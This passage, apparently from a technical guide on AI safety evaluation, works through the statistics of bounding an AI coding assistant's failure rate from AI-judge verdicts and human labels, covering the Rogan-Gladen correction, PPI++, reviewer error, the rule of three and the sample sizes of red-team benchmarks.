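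Other published checks are harder to use. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), humans audited the first rows of each file rather than a random sample. In one file, five of the seven true cases were in the first 22 rows, so the paper warns that the perfect agreement there comes from an unrepresentative slice.

It also helps to check the denominator of a reported error rate. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7% for its judge, on 270 responses labelled by two experts. But 9.6% of 270 is 26, 3.7% is 10, and the remaining 234 are the cases where the judge and experts agreed, so both rates are shares of all 270 responses. The paper also reports that 94.4% of the judge's flags were right, which implies that the judge missed about 13% of the unsafe responses and wrongly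 flagged about 13% of the safe ones.

Some methods try to correct for selective human review afterwards. *AURA* (2026) tests one in a simulation where the judge's mistakes and the choice of which outputs humans check both depend on features of the output. The method reaches about 85% accuracy, which may be enough for deciding what to review next but is far too coarse for a claim about a 2% failure rate.

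### Dividing the calibration labels

The outputs that carry both a reference label and a judge's verdict form the calibration set. The company can choose, within limits, how many of them are failures and how many are acceptable. Lee and colleagues worked out a split that gives the narrowest confidence interval for a fixed number of labels. With failures as the positives, their rule is approximately

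labelled failures ÷ labelled acceptable outputs = [flagged rate ÷ (1 − flagged rate)] × √(share of failures missed ÷ false positive rate).

The judge's error rates are not yet known, so the procedure starts with a pilot of about ten failures and ten acceptable outputs. To avoid estimates of exactly zero or one, it adds one right and one wrong verdict to each group before calculating the rates. Suppose the judge catches nine of ten failures in the pilot and flags none of ten acceptable outputs. The adjusted share of failures missed is 2/12 and the adjusted false positive rate is 1/12, so the square root of their ratio is √2, or 1.41. With a flagged rate of 4.86%, the ratio of failure labels to acceptable-output labels is 0.072. Out of 1,000 labels, about 67 should go to failures and 933 to acceptable outputs.

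Few of the labels go to failures because nearly all outputs are acceptable, so the false positive rate applies to nearly all of them. If the company misjudges the false positive rate by one percentage point, its estimate of the failure rate moves by about 1.2 points, while the same mistake about sensitivity moves it by about 0.01. With a very large evaluation set, the standard error of the estimated failure rate would be about 0.74 points under this split and 1.0 under an equal one. Both are large next to a 2% threshold. Reading 1,000 random tasks and ignoring the judge would give a standard error of about 0.31 points.

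The rule is an approximation that assumes an accurate judge. Here it uses a flagged rate almost five times the true failure rate, and an exact calculation would assign only about 15 labels to failures. Using 67 instead reduces precision only slightly and gives much better evidence of what the judge misses.

Failures are harder to find because nobody knows which outputs are failures until someone has labelled them. At a 1% failure rate, it takes about 6,700 random reviews to find 67. The company can find them faster by sampling more from risky kinds of task. It can also sample more from tasks the judge flagged, but failures the judge missed will then be underrepresented, so the company must weight the results to avoid overestimating the judge's sensitivity.

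### When the reviewers are wrong

All of this treats the reviewers' labels as the truth, as Lee and colleagues openly do. Suppose instead that reviewers catch 95% of failures and wrongly mark 0.5% of acceptable tasks as failures. Most companies would be delighted with reviewers this good. With a true failure rate of 1%, they would report

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.005 × 0.99 = 0.01445,

or about 1.4%. A third of the failures they report are acceptable tasks. In the running example, the company passes if perfect reviewers find at most 12 failures in 1,000 random tasks. A system with a 1% failure rate has about a 79% chance of passing with perfect reviewers and about a 31% chance with these.

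Reviewers' mistakes also distort the judge's measured accuracy. The judge in the running calculation catches 90% of true failures and wrongly flags 4% of acceptable tasks. If its mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers', it will flag only about 61% of the tasks they call failures, because it passes most of the acceptable tasks they marked as failures by mistake. This measured sensitivity could be as high as 97% if equally accurate reviewers misjudge the same tasks as the judge.

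The standard protection is to have two reviewers label each task without seeing each other's labels or the judge's verdict, and a third person settle disagreements. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, they disagree on about 11 tasks in 1,000. If the third person settles those correctly, the reported failure rate is almost exactly the true rate of 1%. If both reviewers always make the same mistakes, they never disagree, so the reported rate stays at 1.4%.

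Reviewers who are colleagues, or who learned about security from the same course, will fall somewhere in between. AI models may also share blind spots, which matters when they help write the reference labels. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, starts from the verdicts of three models. If all three disagree, a fourth model reviews the case, and people inspect 80% of such cases. Disagreement helps identify difficult cases, but it can't reveal a mistake that all three models make. Three experts also inspect some cases at each level of agreement without seeing the models' verdicts, which gives some protection against shared mistakes.

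### Written criteria and honest disagreement

Much disagreement comes from unclear labeling instructions. *How2Everything* (2026) asked people to find critical failures in how-to instructions. Agreement in the first round was poor, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.273 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The study then gave candidates a qualification test and kept the three annotators who best understood the definition. Each of them agreed with the others on roughly 85% to 88% of 200 examples. They still disagreed on more than one example in ten, while the failure rate may have to be known to a fraction of a percent.

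AI responses seem especially hard to label. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten annotators judged each item against a written rule. Their individual votes matched the dataset's label 88.1% of the time for the original user requests but only 72.6% for responses.

Even a clear rule can produce wrong labels if a reviewer adds unwritten exceptions. Lim and Neo checked a judge that flags coding agents for changing files when the user has only asked a question. The human reviewer disagreed with three of the judge's ten verdicts, and by the reviewer's labels, weighted to the full set of sessions, only 55% of the judge's flags seemed correct. In all three cases the agent had edited comments or documentation. The reviewer thought such edits too trivial to count, but the written rule made no exception for them, so Lim and Neo upheld the judge's verdicts. They were probably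 right, but they knew which verdicts were the judge's when they decided, and it's safer if the person who settles disagreements doesn't know this.

Even a well-written rule leaves some cases with more than one reasonable answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that forcing raters to pick a single answer hides this. A rater who thinks both "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable must choose one, and humans and AI judges may break such ties differently. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the model that looked best by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for multiple answers. They suggest letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option.

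A reviewer of the coding assistant's output might find a flaw that exposes data only if the customer has also misconfigured a firewall. As with the disabled security checks, the company should decide how to count such cases before the review begins. Counting them as failures is the cautious choice.

### What agreement statistics leave out

Researchers often summarise the quality of their labels with a single agreement figure. Plain percentage agreement is misleading when failures are rare, for the same reason as accuracy. Cohen's κ tries to correct for this by subtracting the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

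κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) compared a committee of three AI models with human labels on 30 runs of an AI agent. The committee and the humans agreed on 24 runs (80%), but the committee found only one of the five violations the humans had found. The agreement expected by chance was about 77%, so κ was 0.14.

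In that case κ was a reasonable warning sign. But κ also depends on how common failures are, so it can't be compared across datasets. Two independent reviewers with the error rates above would have a κ of about 0.62 on tasks with a 1% failure rate and about 0.89 on tasks with a 50% failure rate, even though their error rates are the same in both.

Agreement between human labellers gives a sense of what to expect from a judge. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, a second expert labelled 100 responses without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. On the hardest question, κ was 0.54 between the experts and 0.52 between judge and human, so the judge agreed with a human about as well as the experts agreed with each other. These κ values don't measure the judge's sensitivity or false positive rate.

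### Estimating errors without reference labels

Latent-class models are meant to remove the need for reference labels. Several judges mark each output, or one judge marks it several times. We then treat the true label as hidden and find the failure rate and judge error rates that best explain the pattern of verdicts. The simplest version assumes that verdicts on the same output are independent given its true label.

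That assumption fails badly for repeated verdicts from the same AI judge. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 verdicts from seven models, with ten on each answer. When a model misjudged an answer once, it tended to misjudge it again. On a set where about half the answers were correct, the correlation between verdicts on the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten verdicts were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones by the design-effect formula.

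A model that assumes the verdicts are independent treats this consistency as evidence of accuracy. Zhang and Martinez tested the standard version in 42 settings, and it underestimated the judge's total error in every one. Its 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts never contained the value calculated from human labels. They added a parameter for the correlation between verdicts, which raised the coverage of those intervals to 90% on the balanced set. Even this version generally needs at least five verdicts per answer, and it can't estimate the failure rate if the judge's J is zero.

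Planting faults is another way to get labels. An engineer inserts a known security defect into acceptable code, so the reference label is known without a review. A hundred planted defects give a quick estimate of sensitivity, and a judge that misses half of them clearly isn't ready.

A good score on planted defects is harder to interpret, because people plant only the defects they can think of. Suppose the judge catches 95% of the familiar kinds and 60% of subtle ones that no engineer thought to plant. If real defects are split evenly between the two, the judge's true sensitivity is about 78%, but the planted test shows 95%. Planted defects also don't show how often the assistant fails, since an engineer decided how many there would be. They work best alongside natural failures from a random sample. If the judge's sensitivity is much higher on the planted defects than on the natural failures,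 the planted ones were too easy.

### An automatic judge that rejected correct work

Automatic tests seem to avoid these problems because they apply the same rule every time. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems, each judged by its own set of tests. OpenAI released it in 2024, after three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the findings of a second review in February 2026.

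At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one problem's tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description doesn't mention, so many correct solutions fail immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for.

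The 59.4% covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts. Unfair tests can make a capable model fail, so flawed problems were more likely to be chosen. If the other 362 problems have no such flaws, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed, or 16%. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that one too.

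A judge that rejects correct work makes a system look worse than it is, which is the safer error for a safety case. Tests that accept defective code could let a false claim pass, and an audit that starts from problems a model often failed is a poor way to find this error. To find it, the company would need reviewers to read a random sample of the code that passed the tests.

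## Computing an upper bound on the failure rate

The company behind the coding assistant draws 20,000 tasks at random from its staged release and runs the AI judge on all of them. The judge flags 972, or 4.86%. The company can pay for 2,000 careful human labels. To support its claim, it has to show, using the verdicts and labels, that the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is below 2%.

The calculations below assume that reviewers make no mistakes and that tasks are independent. If tasks from the same user resemble each other, every bound here is too low and needs to be raised to account for the design effect.

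### Counting failures directly

The company could ignore the judge. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 randomly chosen tasks and find 20 failures, or 1%. The Clopper-Pearson method, which gave the upper bounds in the earlier examples, finds the rate r at which the chance of k or fewer failures in n tasks is only 5%:

sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) × r^i × (1 − r)^(n − i) = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tasks out of n. A spreadsheet can solve this, because the answer is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. For 20 failures in 2,000 tasks the bound is 1.45%, so the company passes. It would still pass with 29 failures, but not with 30.

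Statisticians call this bound exact because it uses the binomial distribution of the failure count. Its guarantee holds for any sample size and any failure rate, including samples with no failures, which the next section covers. A common shortcut is to add 1.645 standard errors to the estimate, which gives 1.37% here. The shortcut assumes that chance errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. When failures are few, the distribution of the count is lopsided, and the shortcut tends to give a bound that is too low.

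### Correcting the flagged rate

To use the judge's 20,000 verdicts, the company has to remove the effect of the judge's mistakes. The equation for the flagged rate in the first section is the same as

flagged rate = false positive rate + J × failure rate,

where J is the judge's sensitivity minus its false positive rate. A system that never failed would still have a flagged rate equal to the false positive rate, and each percentage point of real failures adds J points to it. Solving for the failure rate gives

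failure rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) ÷ J.

For the judge in the running example, J is 0.90 − 0.04 = 0.86, and the estimate is (0.0486 − 0.04) ÷ 0.86 = 1%.

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to AI judges. The calibration set and the deployment can have different failure rates, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

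The company has to measure those error rates. Suppose its 2,000 labeled outputs consist of 500 known failures, of which the judge flags 450, and 1,500 acceptable outputs, of which the judge flags 60. The measured sensitivity is 90% and the measured false positive rate is 4%, so the estimated failure rate is 1%.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The estimate depends on three measured rates, and each has its own chance error. Write r for the failure rate, q for the flagged rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false positive rate. For small errors,

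error in r ≈ [error in q − (1 − r) × error in f − r × error in s] ÷ J.

The three rates come from separate samples, so their variances add. With N judged tasks, n₀ known acceptable outputs and n₁ known failures,

variance of the estimate ≈ [q(1 − q)/N + (1 − r)² × f(1 − f)/n₀ + r² × s(1 − s)/n₁] ÷ J².

The three terms in the square brackets contribute very unequally:

| Measured rate | Sample | Share of the variance |
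|---|---|---|
| **Flagged rate** | 20,000 judged tasks | 8.4% |
| **False positive rate** | 1,500 acceptable outputs | 91.5% |
| **Sensitivity** | 500 known failures | 0.07% |

The standard error is 0.61 percentage points. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the estimate gives an upper bound of 2.002%, which is slightly too high to support the company's claim.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, which applies to the 99% of outputs that are acceptable. The 60 false alarms among 1,500 outputs could easily have been 50 or 70. Running the judge on more tasks would barely lower the bound, which would still be 1.96% with a million judged tasks instead of 20,000.

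Most of the 500 known failures do little to lower the bound. With 100 known failures and 1,900 acceptable outputs, the bound would fall to about 1.90% and the company would pass. Finding 500 failures by random review would also take about 50,000 human labels, so the company would have to get them from older versions, customers' reports or planted defects, and the judge's sensitivity to those failures may differ.

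Dividing by J² makes the estimate much less precise when the judge is weak. It multiplies the sampling-error terms in the square brackets by four if J is 0.5, and by a hundred if J is 0.1. Fiedler saw this effect on biology questions, where J was 0.09 for one judge's verdicts on one model's answers, and the corrected interval for that model's accuracy covered most of the range from 0% to 100%. Even with the good judge in the running example, the corrected estimate would be negative about one time in twenty when the true failure rate is 1%. The usual practice is to report a negative estimate as zero.

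Lee and colleagues use a refined version of the interval that Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel published in 2014 for estimating how common animal diseases are. The refinement adds one right and one wrong verdict to each calibration group, makes a similar small adjustment to the judged set, and shifts the centre of the interval slightly. Lee and colleagues tested it on 100 random splits of Chatbot Arena data for each of six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time and were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

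In the running example, the upper end of the refined interval is 1.94%, so the company passes with the refined formula and fails with the simpler one. By a rough calculation, if the system's true failure rate were exactly 2%, the simpler formula would wrongly pass it in about 4% of repeated trials and the refined formula in about 5%. Either formula is defensible here, but the company has to choose one before it sees the results.

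### Using the judge to adjust a human count

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, starts from the human labels instead. Reviewers label a random sample and the judge marks the same outputs, along with a much larger set that no human reads. If the judge flags more outputs in the human sample than in the large set, the sample probably contains more failures than usual, so the method lowers the human count. The general form is

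estimate = share of failures in the human sample + w × (flagged rate in the large set − flagged rate in the human sample),

where w is the weight given to the judge. The original version of PPI, from 2023, uses w = 1. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the weight that makes the variance smallest.

Suppose reviewers find 20 failures in 2,000 random tasks, a rate of 1%, and the judge flags 110 of those tasks, or 5.5%. The judge flags 4.86% of the other 20,000 tasks. PPI would subtract the whole 0.64-point difference from the reviewers' 1% and report a failure rate of 0.36%. That is a big adjustment given that most of the extra flags are probably false alarms. PPI++ subtracts about a sixth of the difference and reports 0.89%.

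For a very large judged set, Fiedler gives the best weight as approximately r(1 − r)J ÷ [q(1 − q)], which is 0.18 in the running example. With only ten judged tasks per human label, the best weight falls to 0.17. As J approaches zero, so does the best weight, and PPI++ reduces to the failure rate estimated from the human labels alone. The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by J, so it becomes unstable as J approaches zero.

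The methods are more closely related than they look. If the calibration set is a random sample, setting w = 1/J in the formula gives exactly the Rogan-Gladen estimate. The same 2,000 random labels and 20,000 verdicts can therefore give four different bounds, depending only on the weight:

| Method | Weight on the judge | Standard error (percentage points) | Bound from the normal shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
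| **Human count alone** | 0 | 0.22 | 1.37% |
| **PPI++** | 0.17 | 0.21 | 1.34% |
| **PPI** | 1 | 0.47 | 1.77% |
| **Rogan-Gladen** | 1.16 | 0.54 | 1.89% |

The order of the last two rows holds in general. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that PPI has strictly smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. It also proposes a more elaborate estimator from the theory of missing data, and shows that this estimator is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples when outcomes are yes-or-no. But in the running example, both PPI and the Rogan-Gladen correction are worse than ignoring the judge.

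PPI++ needs human labels on a random sample of the outputs the claim covers. Fiedler points out that a new model therefore generally needs a new calibration set, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction can reuse old labels if the judge's error rates are the same for the old and new models.

### Testing the claim with a moved threshold

A company that only needs to know whether it meets the 2% limit can run a hypothesis test instead of calculating a bound. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes one. The test assumes that the system's failure rate is at or above the limit, and the system passes only if the judge's verdicts would be unlikely under that assumption.

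The first step is to measure the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate on the human-labelled set, and use them to move the threshold. A system that fails exactly 2% of the time would have an expected flagged rate of

0.04 + 0.86 × 0.02 = 5.72%,

so a flagged rate below 5.72% is some evidence that the system is under the limit.

The company can't pass every system with a flagged rate below 5.72%, because chance could easily produce one. The second step therefore lowers the threshold to allow for chance error in all three measured rates. With t for the limit on the failure rate and m for the moved threshold,

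passing mark = m − 1.645 × √[m(1 − m)/N + t² × s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/n₀].

The formula uses the same terms as the Rogan-Gladen variance but calculates them for a system exactly at the limit. With 500 known failures and 1,500 acceptable outputs, the square root is 0.523 percentage points, so the passing mark is 4.8597%.

The last step is to compare the flagged rate with this threshold. The system passes if its rate is below the threshold, which means at most 971 flags in 20,000 tasks. The judge flagged 972, so the system fails.

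Feng and colleagues evaluated their test on simulated systems with failure rates from 1% to 50%. Their main illustration uses 100 human labels, 10,000 judged outputs and a failure threshold of 25%. Across 1,000 trials per setting, every method they compared kept the rate of false passes at about 5% or below. Their test passed more safe systems when the judge was better, but it beat counting failures in the human labels alone only when the judge had high sensitivity and few false alarms. The PPI methods usually did better than their test, especially with poor judges.

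An "oracle" version of the test, which receives the judge's true error rates instead of estimating them, beat every other method, including PPI. The gap between the oracle and the ordinary test shows how much precision is lost by estimating those rates.

Experiments on real data gave similar results. Two small open models classified comments as toxic or hateful, and larger models judged whether the classifications were correct. In a further experiment, the judges looked for unsafe answers from the chatbot Alpaca-7B. Combining two judges with different prompts, and flagging an output only when both flagged it, performed better than using either prompt alone.

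The problem is much easier with a 25% threshold than in most safety cases. If the failure rate is near 25%, 100 random labels contain about 25 failures for measuring the judge's sensitivity, compared with about two if the rate is near 2%.

### Does the test keep its promise?

Feng and colleagues say that their test is guaranteed to control false passes in finite samples, meaning at the sample sizes people have in practice. Their theorem shows only that the chance of a false pass is at most 5% plus a remainder of unspecified size, which shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of each sample size. With 25 known failures, one over the square root is 0.2, so there is no reason to assume the remainder is negligible.

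It can be large, even with the sample sizes in their main illustration. Suppose a judge catches 95% of failures and never raises a false alarm, and a system fails exactly 25% of the time. If 25 of the 100 human-labelled outputs are failures, the judge has about a 28% chance of catching them all. Measured sensitivity is then 100% and the measured false positive rate is zero, so the formula calculates no uncertainty for either. The moved threshold is 25%, the passing mark is about 24.3%, and the expected flagged rate is only 23.75%. When the judge catches all 25 failures, the system therefore passes about nine times in ten, so the overall chance of a false pass is about 25%, five times the stated level.

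The paper's simulations don't show this, because their judges raise some false alarms and the uncertainty about the false-alarm rate gives the test a wide margin. The same is true in the running example, where the chance of a false pass is about 4%. The Lang-Reiczigel interval would also prevent most of the damage here, because it adds one right and one wrong verdict, so 25 out of 25 would count as 26 out of 27.

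Feng and colleagues note among their limitations that the normal approximation may lose precision when failures are rare or calibration sets are extremely small, and they suggest using Clopper-Pearson bounds instead. One way to do this is to compute an exact limit for each of the three rates, allowing each a third of the 5% error, and then combine the worst values. This raises the bound in the running example from 2.0% to about 2.6%. The guarantee doesn't depend on the normal approximation, but it is very cautious because it assumes that all three measurements are badly off in the unfavorable direction at once.

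A real example in their appendix shows how bad luck in calibration can make a system look safe. A hate-speech classifier was wrong about 41% of the time, above the 30% limit. The human-labelled set had only 25 tweets. The classifier was right about 17 of them, but the judge wrongly objected to nine of those 17, giving a measured false positive rate of 53%. This moved the threshold for the judge's flagged rate to 67%. The judge flagged only about 45% of the large set, so the classifier passed. Because the judge had looked much worse on the 17 tweets than it was, the test counted too many of its later flags as false alarms. A human count of errors in another 25 tweets led to the same wrong decision, because the classifier happened to get only three of them wrong.

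The test also assumes the company has already chosen its judge. If it tries several judges on the calibration set and keeps the one that looks best, the chance of a false pass goes up. Feng and colleagues recommend choosing the judge on separate data.

### Four ways to spend 2,000 labels

The judge can also decide which tasks people read, a design that might be called sorted review. Reviewers check all 972 flagged tasks and find 180 real failures. They spend the remaining 1,028 labels on a random sample of the 19,028 tasks that the judge passed, and find one failure. The sample covers about 1 in 18.5 of the passed tasks, so one failure in it implies about 18.5 among all of them. The estimated failure rate is therefore (180 + 18.5) ÷ 20,000, or 0.99%.

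The company can split the 5% error probability equally between the flagged and passed tasks, so each bound holds at 97.5% confidence. Flagged failures then make up at most 1.04% of all tasks. At most 0.54% of the passed tasks are failures, which is 0.51% of all tasks. Adding the two gives an upper bound of about 1.56% on the overall failure rate, at 95% confidence.

| Design | What reviewers label | Estimate | Standard error (percentage points) | Normal shortcut | Exact limits |
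|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rogan-Gladen correction** | 500 known failures, 1,500 acceptable outputs | 1.00% | 0.61 | 2.00% | 2.6% |
| **Direct count** | 2,000 random tasks | 1.00% | 0.22 | 1.37% | 1.45% |
| **Sorted review** | 972 flagged tasks, 1,028 random passed tasks | 0.99% | 0.11 | 1.18% | 1.56% |
| **PPI++** | 2,000 random tasks | 1.00% | 0.21 | 1.34% | No simple version |

Most of the gap between the PPI++ upper bound of 1.34% and the direct count's 1.45% comes from comparing a normal approximation with an exact bound. A fair comparison uses the same kind of bound for both. The judge's verdicts reduce the variance by about 14%, which is equivalent to adding 340 human labels to the original 2,000. An exact bound from 2,340 labels would be about 1.41%.

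Sorted review has by far the smallest standard error, but its exact bound is higher than that of the direct count. One reason is that reviewers found only one failure among the passed tasks they checked. If they had found two, the bound would have been 1.71%. The normal approximation is unreliable for such a small count, so the 1.18% in the table is not suitable for a safety case. The other reason is that adding two separate limits gives a looser bound than necessary, since the failure rates in both groups are unlikely to be at their limits together. A method that treated the groups jointly would give an upper bound below 1.56%.

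Sorted review has a practical advantage that the bound doesn't reflect. Reviewers find 181 real failures, compared with 20 in a random sample, so engineers can learn far more about what to fix.

The company should probably use the direct count as its main evidence. The count passes comfortably, its bound is exact, and the company doesn't have to defend the judge's accuracy. The judge's verdicts on the same tasks are still worth keeping, because they show how well the judge works before the company uses it for anything else.

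### When a judge saves labels

A judge saves human labels if its verdicts predict the human ones closely. For PPI++, with n human labels and N judged outputs, the share of the variance that the judge removes is

[r(1 − r)J² ÷ q(1 − q)] × N ÷ (N + n).

When failures and false alarms are both rare, the part in square brackets is roughly the judge's sensitivity times the share of its flags that are real failures. In the running example, the sensitivity is 90% and 18.5% of the flags are real failures, so the product is about 17%. The exact value is 16%, which falls to 14% with ten judged tasks per human label.

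If the judge's false positive rate were 0.1% instead of 4%, about 90% of its flags would be real failures. PPI++ would then remove 74% of the variance, making the estimate from 2,000 labels as precise as one from about 7,600 labels without the judge. The standard error would fall from 0.21 to 0.11 percentage points, and the bound from 1.34% to about 1.19%. These figures also rely on the normal approximation, which is unreliable when the human sample contains only about 20 failures and two false alarms.

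| False positive rate (sensitivity 90%, failure rate 1%) | Share of flags that are real | Variance removed by PPI++ | 2,000 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4%** | 19% | 14% | 2,340 |
| **1%** | 48% | 38% | 3,250 |
| **0.1%** | 90% | 74% | 7,560 |

The benefit also depends on how often the system fails. If the assistant failed on half of its tasks, the original judge, with its 4% false positive rate, would remove about two thirds of the variance. Good results for a judge on a benchmark where models often fail are therefore weak evidence of its value for a system that rarely fails.

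The Rogan-Gladen correction needs a much better judge before it outperforms a human count. Lee and colleagues derived the condition for an unlimited number of judged outputs. A judge that is equally accurate on failures and acceptable outputs must be right about 85% of the time when the system fails half the time. At a failure rate of 1%, the required accuracy under the same formula is about 99%.

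Feng and colleagues give a similar condition for their test. With a random calibration set, it beats a human count if

J² > [t² × s(1 − s)/r + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/(1 − r)] ÷ [r(1 − r)].

The judge in the running example has a J² of 0.74. For a 25% limit and a system that fails 15% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.49, so the test performs better than a human count. For the company's 2% limit and a 1% failure rate, the right-hand side is 4.1, and the test performs much worse. In that case, with sensitivity still at 90%, the false positive rate would have to be below about 0.45% for the test to perform better than a human count.

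Simulations support PPI++ as the safer way to use a judge of uncertain quality. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* finds that PPI and the paper's own estimator have less bias and more efficient intervals than the Rogan-Gladen correction across a wide range of settings. When Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models, the PPI++ intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time at every level of judge quality he tried.

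His results on real exam questions are less clear-cut. He used one judge to compare two models' accuracy, and gave the Rogan-Gladen correction and PPI++ the same number of human labels. On maths questions, the interval for the difference was about 26 percentage points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 8 with PPI++. On biology questions, where the judge was much weaker, the widths were 116 and 11 points. But the PPI++ interval for biology ran from 9 to 20 points and missed the true difference, which was 5. With a judge that poor, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for a better formula.

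Prior knowledge about the judge can also reduce the number of human labels needed. Feng and colleagues restricted the measured error rates to a range the evaluator already believed, such as a sensitivity within 5% of a known value. More safe systems then passed, particularly with fewer than 50 human labels. But if the assumed range is wrong, the test may pass unsafe systems too often, so a safety case that relies on the range needs separate evidence for it.

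When a system rarely fails, a company that wants its judge to reduce the number of labels it needs gains far more from reducing false alarms than from catching the last few failures. Raising the judge's sensitivity from 90% to 100% would increase the share of variance PPI++ removes from 14% to only about 18%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would increase it to 74%.

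## Claims about rare failures

The 2% limit covers ordinary security defects, most of which customers' own reviewers catch before the code goes live. Some failures are much worse. Suppose the company also claims that the coding assistant writes code that sends a customer's passwords to an outside server in fewer than 1 in 10,000 completed tasks. That limit permits up to about 100 leaks in 1,000,000 tasks. The 2,000 human labels that were enough for the 2% claim provide little evidence for this one. If the assistant leaked passwords in 1 task in 10,000, reviewers reading 2,000 random tasks would have about an 82% chance of finding no leak.

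### The rule of three

If each task fails with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in n tasks is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. Under this rule, a claim needs about 300 trials without a failure for a limit of 1%, 3,000 for 0.1% and 30,000 for 0.01%. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

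To show that customers should expect less than one leak in 1,000,000 tasks, the company would need 3,000,000 test tasks without a leak. In general, it has to test three times as many tasks as customers will complete in the period.

Good systems often fail a test that allows no failures. With 30,000 tasks and a limit of 1 in 10,000, a system that leaks at half the limit has only a 22% chance of passing, and one that leaks at a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance. The company could plan to allow one leak instead. It would then need about 47,400 tasks by the Clopper-Pearson method, and the system at a tenth of the limit would pass 92% of the time. The company has to make this choice in advance. If it planned to allow no leaks but extended the test to 47,400 tasks whenever it found one leak in the first 30,000, a system exactly at the limit would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

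The rule assumes that tasks are independent. Suppose 3,000 clean tasks came from 300 users, ten from each, with the earlier correlation of 0.1 between tasks from the same user. The beta-binomial, a standard model for clustered counts, then gives a bound of about 0.14%, compared with 0.1% from the rule. Dividing the 3,000 tasks by the design effect of 1.9 before applying the rule gives 0.19%, which is too cautious in this case.

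### What a clean benchmark can show

In July 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applied this arithmetic to eight red-team suites, which are mostly sets of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Its author, Bandana Kaur, works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company. The paper favours discriminating attacks over larger benchmarks, which may suit such a company, but anyone can check the calculations.

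Kaur ran no models for the audit, which uses only the number of prompts in each suite and assumed harm rates. Zero harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, one of the most cited suites, would bound the harm rate at 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. The same result on the largest suite, which has 2,100 prompts, would bound it at 0.14%. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers on AdvBench 59.4% of the time. At a rate of 1%, that chance falls to 0.5%. AdvBench can therefore detect common harms but is much too small to detect rare ones.

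A bound shows which failure rates are hard to reconcile with a test that found no failures. Kaur also uses a likelihood ratio to measure how much such a result should change someone's mind. The ratio compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%. The chance of finding no failures on AdvBench is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower, so the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the chance of the higher one from 50% to 44%. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same result would lower it from 50% to about 7%.

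The number of clean prompts needed to shift the odds by a given factor is approximately

prompts = ln(factor) ÷ (higher rate − lower rate).

Shifting the odds tenfold in favor of a 0.05% failure rate over a 0.1% rate takes about 4,600 prompts with no failures. How large the shift should be depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and both rates start out equally likely, the evidence should shift the odds a hundredfold, which takes about 9,200 prompts.

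These figures depend on Kaur's decision to compare each rate with half that rate. Comparing it with a rate near zero would halve the number of prompts needed. Kaur's "impossibility" result also depends partly on the assumed testing budget. Kaur concludes that no feasible benchmark can shift the odds even twofold for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, but defines "feasible" as at most 100,000 independent trials. With ten million trials, the boundary would be a hundred times lower.

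The paper also claims that a test with no harmful answers can outweigh a single reproduced failure. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, however, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful answers or about three. A single harmful answer is fewer than expected at either rate, so it favours the lower rate, just as no harmful answers would. Kaur acknowledges this in the body of the paper. At 0.1% and 0.05%, a single harmful answer favours the higher rate and is stronger evidence than a test with none, which favours the lower rate.

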